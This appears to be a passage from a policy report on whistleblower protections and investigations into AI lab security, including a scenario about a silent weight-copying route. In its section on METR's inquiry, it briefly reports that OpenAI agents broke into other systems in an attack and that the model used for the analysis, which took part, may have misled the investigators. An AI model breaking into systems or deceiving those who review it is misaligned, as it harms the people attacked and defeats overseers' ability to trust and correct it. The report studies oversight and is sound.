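There is no single federal whistleblower law, and federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would fill much of this gap for AI.

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", defined as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The employee would need only a reasonable belief, not proof that anyone had stolen anything, that the company had broken a law or that 50 people might die. Aschenbrenner's warning about weights would easily qualify.

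It is less clear whether the bill covers his warning about secrets. The bill refers to artificial "systems", which it defines as things like software and tools, so a training method written in a chat message may not qualify. An old model might not qualify either, because the test is whether the technology was state of the art when the weakness existed.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone at the company with power to act. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, damages and twice their lost pay. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

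AIWI has identified remaining gaps in the bill's protections, including for outside evaluators hired to test models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The bill would make it safer to send a warning but would not ensure that anyone could act on it, because it would not set a security standard or give any agency new power to inspect a company's systems.

It had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists no action on it after its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Members have also put forward broader proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,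 2026), one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could check an insider's report on the spot.

### The European Union

Weak security can be illegal by itself in the European Union. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble mentions model theft. "Adequate" is vague, but an engineer reporting weak security would not have to show that the company broke a promise or predict a disaster.

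The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions to the person who made the report. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on the same day. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

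The directive protects staff, former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix to its policy. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. But it works through the laws of EU countries, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on Irish law, while a colleague in San Francisco probably could not use the directive to get her job back, though she could still send the AI Office an anonymous report.

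### Investors and government customers

The SEC accepts tips about any company, public or private, that may have misled investors. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its rules also forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact it, which was the subject of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. But a claim about weak security qualifies only if the company misled investors about it. To be protected by the law that created this programme, an employee must report to the SEC itself, not just to a manager.

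Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its employees another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at listed companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. They have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. OpenAI was still planning its listing that month, so its staff could not rely on the same protection.

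Listed companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, and disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic's engineers will therefore have more official statements to compare with what they see at work. But the incident rule does not cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. Baig's suit against Meta also shows that a general complaint about security may not count as a report of a securities violation, so an engineer should name the statement to investors that she thinks is false.

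In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The False Claims Act could apply to any of them that falsely claimed to meet a contract's security requirements. But the security terms in such contracts usually protect the government's data, not the supplier's product, so an engineer would need to find a term that covers the model weights, or a false answer the company gave to win the contract. The Justice Department can demand documents and testimony, and the Act gives employees and contractors double their lost pay if the company retaliates.

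A separate federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety related to a government contract. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager. The law could help someone whose company runs a model for a federal agency, even if nobody has lied.

### Trade secrets and classified work

A useful report on a security flaw may contain trade secrets, such as where the company keeps its weights and how an intruder could reach them. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect them for giving the secrets to a journalist, and it may not help if the flaw is dangerous but legal. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get evidence.

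Classified information is harder to report. An engineer on a secret government project cannot send its details to California's Attorney General, the AI Office or a lawyer without security clearance. She would usually need to go to the agency's inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the same flaw affects unclassified systems, she may be able to report that part elsewhere, but she should ask a lawyer with security clearance which details she can disclose.

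### An engineer who finds a silent copying route

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco discovers that a backup account can copy the weights of the company's best model to an outside server without setting off an alert. With her manager's permission, she proves it by copying a meaningless file of the same size. She reports the flaw to the security team, and a month later her manager tells her the fix will have to wait until after the next release.

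| Channel | What would make her report fit | Where her protection runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's anonymous line | The flaw is enough to report | Her details may identify her, and the company may decide to accept the risk |
| California Attorney General | The published framework promises such alerts, or she is a covered employee and can connect theft to a catastrophic risk | She meets neither condition, or she is a contractor |
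| EU AI Office | The company offers the model in the EU and its security is inadequate | EU law probably does not protect her job in California |
| SEC | The company told investors that it monitors all copying of weights | The company said nothing specific |
| Justice Department, under the False Claims Act | A federal contract required the alert and the company falsely claimed to have it | The contract covers only government data |
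| FBI | Logs suggest that someone has already taken the weights | The flaw alone is not a crime |
| A journalist | Any evidence the journalist finds convincing | She has almost no protection under these US laws |

An employee who works on securing model weights should first read the company's published framework. If it promises alerts on large transfers, she can report a violation to the Attorney General whatever her job title. If it does not, her best argument is probably that her work makes her a covered employee and that the company itself has found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Without such a finding, she might have no clear protection under SB 53, however dangerous the flaw she knows about.

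The insider's first report to the security team is valuable because it shows what the company knew and when. She should keep a note of the report's reference number, but not take the logs home or copy any real model weights to prove her point. A lawyer can tell her which documents she may keep. The Attorney General can ask the company for the others when investigating a suspected violation.

The public may never hear about any of this. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Even if the engineer later tells a reporter only that "security was not taken seriously", she may have given an official the server's name and the date months earlier.

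## How an investigator could check a specific claim

An official, director or auditor who gets a server's name and a date from an insider still needs to find out whether the insider was right. The company holds most of the evidence, and some of it disappears within months, so the order of the investigator's steps matters.

1. **Fix the claim and its dates.** Before opening any records, write down the asset, the people, the period and the result that would refute the claim. Ask the insider privately to fill the gaps.
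2. **Preserve the records.** Tell the company in writing to stop deleting logs, chats and emails, including those of people who have left. Copy the important files and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. **List who holds them.** OpenAI has used Slack, GitHub and Microsoft's cloud, for example, and those companies may have kept records that OpenAI has since deleted.
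4. **Test.** Try to reproduce the weakness with a harmless file instead of relying on anyone's description of it.
5. **Let both sides answer.** Show the company and the insider the draft findings, correct any errors and print the objections that remain. Neither should be able to veto the conclusion.
6. **Publish a finding that does not help attackers.** State the asset, the rough number of people who could reach it, how long the flaw was open and whether the company has closed it. Leave out the server names and the method, and wait for the repair.

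Preservation should come before the interviews, because a manager who hears about an inquiry has time to tidy up.

### Whether hundreds of engineers could have taken the weights

To test Saunders's claim about GPT-4, an investigator would check whether there were three months in a row between 2022 and June 2024 when at least 200 engineers could have copied out its weights without permission.

The investigator would start by finding every copy of the weights, because a thief would choose the worst-guarded one. A model in use may have copies on the cluster that trained it, the servers that run it, backups and test machines.

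The investigator can next check the permission history. Many companies keep their access rules in a system that stores every past edit with its date and author, so an engineer can recover the rules as they stood on 1 March 2023, for example. The investigator can then compare those rules with that day's staff list to identify who could open each copy directly.

A count of the names on the permissions list will be too low, because Saunders was describing ways around the rules. Suppose 12 administrators can open the storage that holds the weights. A program that schedules computing jobs can open it too, and 240 other engineers can change that program's code. The list has 12 names, but 252 people have a path to the weights. If a colleague must approve every change to the program, none of the 240 engineers can use that path alone. The investigator would use the tickets in which staff recorded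 flaws to help trace such routes, then repeat the count for each week of the period.

A tester could then rebuild the old setup on isolated machines and use an ordinary engineer's account to copy out a dummy file of the same size, four terabytes. At one gigabit per second, the copy would take about nine hours, so the tester also needs to know whether an alarm would have gone off in that time and whether anyone was on duty to respond.

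An investigator could check the copying logs for signs that anyone used the route. Finding none would not refute Saunders, who never said that anyone took the weights. But a large transfer by an engineer without permission would prove that the route worked.

Saunders's claim is easier to confirm than to refute. A single flaw that was open to enough people for long enough would confirm it. To refute it, an investigator would have to account for every copy and every flaw over more than two years, including flaws nobody recorded. OpenAI could shorten the search by releasing Saunders from any remaining duty of confidentiality for a private interview, so that he could identify the flaws he meant.

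### Whether managers ignored warnings

An investigator should collect every security warning that reached senior managers in a fixed period, or a random sample if there are hundreds. Neither side should choose the warnings, because a critic will hand over those that led to no action and the company will hand over those it acted on.

For each warning, the investigator would record when the employee sent it, who replied, when staff opened and closed a ticket, and why they closed it. The reason matters because staff may close a ticket when they have fixed the flaw, when a manager has accepted the risk, or when another ticket covers the same problem. Someone should retest a few of the flaws marked as fixed.

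An investigator can learn more from closing times by comparing them. Suppose a company usually fixed serious flaws within 30 days, but took 150 days whenever the fix would have delayed a release. That would suggest managers put releases first, even if nobody wrote it down. If every serious flaw took 150 days, understaffing would be a likelier explanation. The budget files should then show whether the head of security asked for more people and who refused.

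Board minutes are usually brief, so the slides and papers that directors received before a meeting are often better evidence. Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when its board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would help an investigator tell which warnings executives withheld from the directors and which the directors heard but did not act on.

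### Whether the 2023 intruder was a private individual

OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker who got into the company's internal forum was a private individual with no known foreign ties. To check this, an investigator needs the forensic report, if there is one, and should find out who wrote it and how soon after the intrusion, because the executives may have formed their view before the examination ended.

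The investigator would then separate what the examiners found from what they inferred. The examiners may have found an internet address, a login time or a hacking tool. Attributing these to a lone hacker is an inference, and its strength depends on how easily a spy could have left the same traces. Crude tools are weak evidence of a lone hacker, because state hackers also use such tools when they work well enough. A message in which the hacker boasted or demanded money would be somewhat stronger evidence. The best evidence would be an identified person whose devices and bank records the police had examined.

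Usually only the police or a court can make an internet provider name the customer behind an IP address. OpenAI did not call the FBI, and the provider may have deleted its records of who used the address by now. An inquiry that began in late 2026 might therefore be able to check the executives' reasoning but not identify the hacker. It could still give the IP addresses and any malicious files to intelligence agencies and security companies, which may have linked them to a known group since 2023.

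OpenAI might argue that the report is confidential legal advice, especially if its lawyers commissioned it, but courts do not always accept that argument. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a forensic report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work.

| Claim | Would confirm it | Would refute it | Would leave it open |
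|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4's weights | At least 200 had a path for three months, and a test copy gets out | Complete records show that far fewer had a path, or that the flaws only let people run the model | The permission history starts too late, or nobody can reconstruct the alarms |
| Managers ignored warnings | Managers received them, and nobody with authority considered them | Managers acted, or weighed the warnings and knowingly accepted the risk | The discussions took place by phone or in deleted chats |
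| The 2023 intruder was a private individual | An identified person, with no sign of state payment or contact after a police search | The addresses or tools match a state group and few others | The trail ends at a rented server |

A manager who knowingly accepted a serious risk may still deserve more blame than one who never read the warning.

### What is lost when logs expire

Companies tend to keep emails, tickets and access rules for years because staff need them for their work. Logs of who opened or copied a file take up far more space, and many companies delete them after 90 days. An investigator today might establish, for example, that 250 people could have copied GPT-4 in 2023 without being able to tell whether any of them did.

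If a company has deleted its logs, other records can supply some of the missing evidence. Cloud providers often charge for data that leaves their networks, so an old invoice might show several unexplained terabytes. But a developer moves so much data that one theft could easily go unnoticed in a monthly bill. A backup may also contain a few weeks of the deleted logs.

### Who could investigate

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Skill |
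|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Almost everything the company holds | Weak if the directors are reviewing their own decisions | Usually has to hire specialists |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | The company pays it and may keep its report private | Strong in forensics |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Often unpaid, but needs the company's goodwill for future work | Strong on how models behave, less so on break-ins |
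| Regulator | Can demand records if the claim falls under a law it enforces | Strong, though its priorities change with its leaders | Varies, and it may need outside help |
| Court | Documents from both sides and sworn testimony | Strong | Relies on each side's experts |
| Legislature | Can issue subpoenas if a committee supports them | Independent of the company, but members have political aims | Small staffs with little time |

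A forensic firm working for directors who joined after the events could probably check Saunders's claim best. The firm would have the necessary skill and access, and the directors would have no decisions of their own to defend. The directors would have to promise in advance to publish the result. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike afterward to validate its key findings, but a firm hired for that purpose may not have looked for what OpenAI missed.

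A court can better establish whether managers ignored warnings, because lawyers can question the managers under oath. But a lawsuit requires a legal claim, and it can end before anyone rules on the facts, as the SolarWinds case did.

Members of Congress have mostly had to rely on voluntary answers. On 31 July 2026, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat requested a briefing from OpenAI in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In another letter, from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 House members asked the company 23 numbered questions, including whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident and how it had responded. Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and listed many unanswered questions, but did not report any answer about warnings. None of these letters was a subpoena,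 so OpenAI could legally decline to answer.

### The terms METR accepted at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the evaluator METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. These terms show what a developer may offer an outsider, though the inquiry did not concern theft by people. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

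OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts showing the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's agents. It also set the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

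The agreement described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) excluded assessments of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Someone checking an employee's claim about weak security would need to examine all of these.

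The investigators also had to trust OpenAI on some points. The company told them that replacing the affected software on 6 July had erased the messages agents had left there. METR saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps. An urgent repair can destroy evidence unintentionally, so a company should copy a system before wiping it.

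Casar objected that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access instead of releasing the logs. He pointed out that the agreed dates excluded both the agents' use of message boards from May and the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed access to only one week of data.

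METR's account largely supports the complaint about dates. It is less clear that OpenAI was trying to obstruct the inquiry, since OpenAI supplied more transcripts when METR said the set it had received was incomplete. METR also reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise.

METR acknowledged other weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also said that it depends on good relationships with developers and had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but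 METR stood by its conclusions.

These terms were still better than those in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An investigator checking an insider's claim should ask for more than METR got in August. The claim should determine which dates the investigation covers, and the investigator should be free to publish a list of the records the company refused to provide.

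### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States once had a body for this kind of inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021. Its members were government officials and private security experts. In April 2024 it published a review of a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

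The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had said that the hackers probably took the key from a crash file, which a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft later told the board that it had no evidence the file contained the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

Microsoft had also said it no longer had logs that would show the theft. The board could not determine how the hackers got the key, but it reached firm conclusions about Microsoft's security from interviews and documents. An inquiry into how secure OpenAI was in 2023 could have the same mixed result.

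The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide might not have. The order creating the board also required it to review the SolarWinds attack first. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board never did, so it did not examine Andrew Harris's warnings to Microsoft.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

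### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

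The auditors' task comes from an accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work and reports to the board committee. Those controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. Mascellino's summary does not mention employees' allegations or the theft of model weights.

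On that description, Saunders's claim would fall outside the audit unless a company's contract with its auditor covered more than the accord does. The emails warning OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring are closer to the auditor's task, because an auditor could check whether the monitoring now works and whether staff fix the problems it detects. But the auditor would have no obvious reason to investigate how an executive answered an email months earlier.

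Auditors may vary in quality, and a company comparing two bids may well prefer the firm that asks to see fewer logs. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to keep those who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't.

The companies could use the contracts they have to sign this month to extend the audits to insider claims. For example, the contracts could require the auditor to tell the board committee what it did about each report from an employee.
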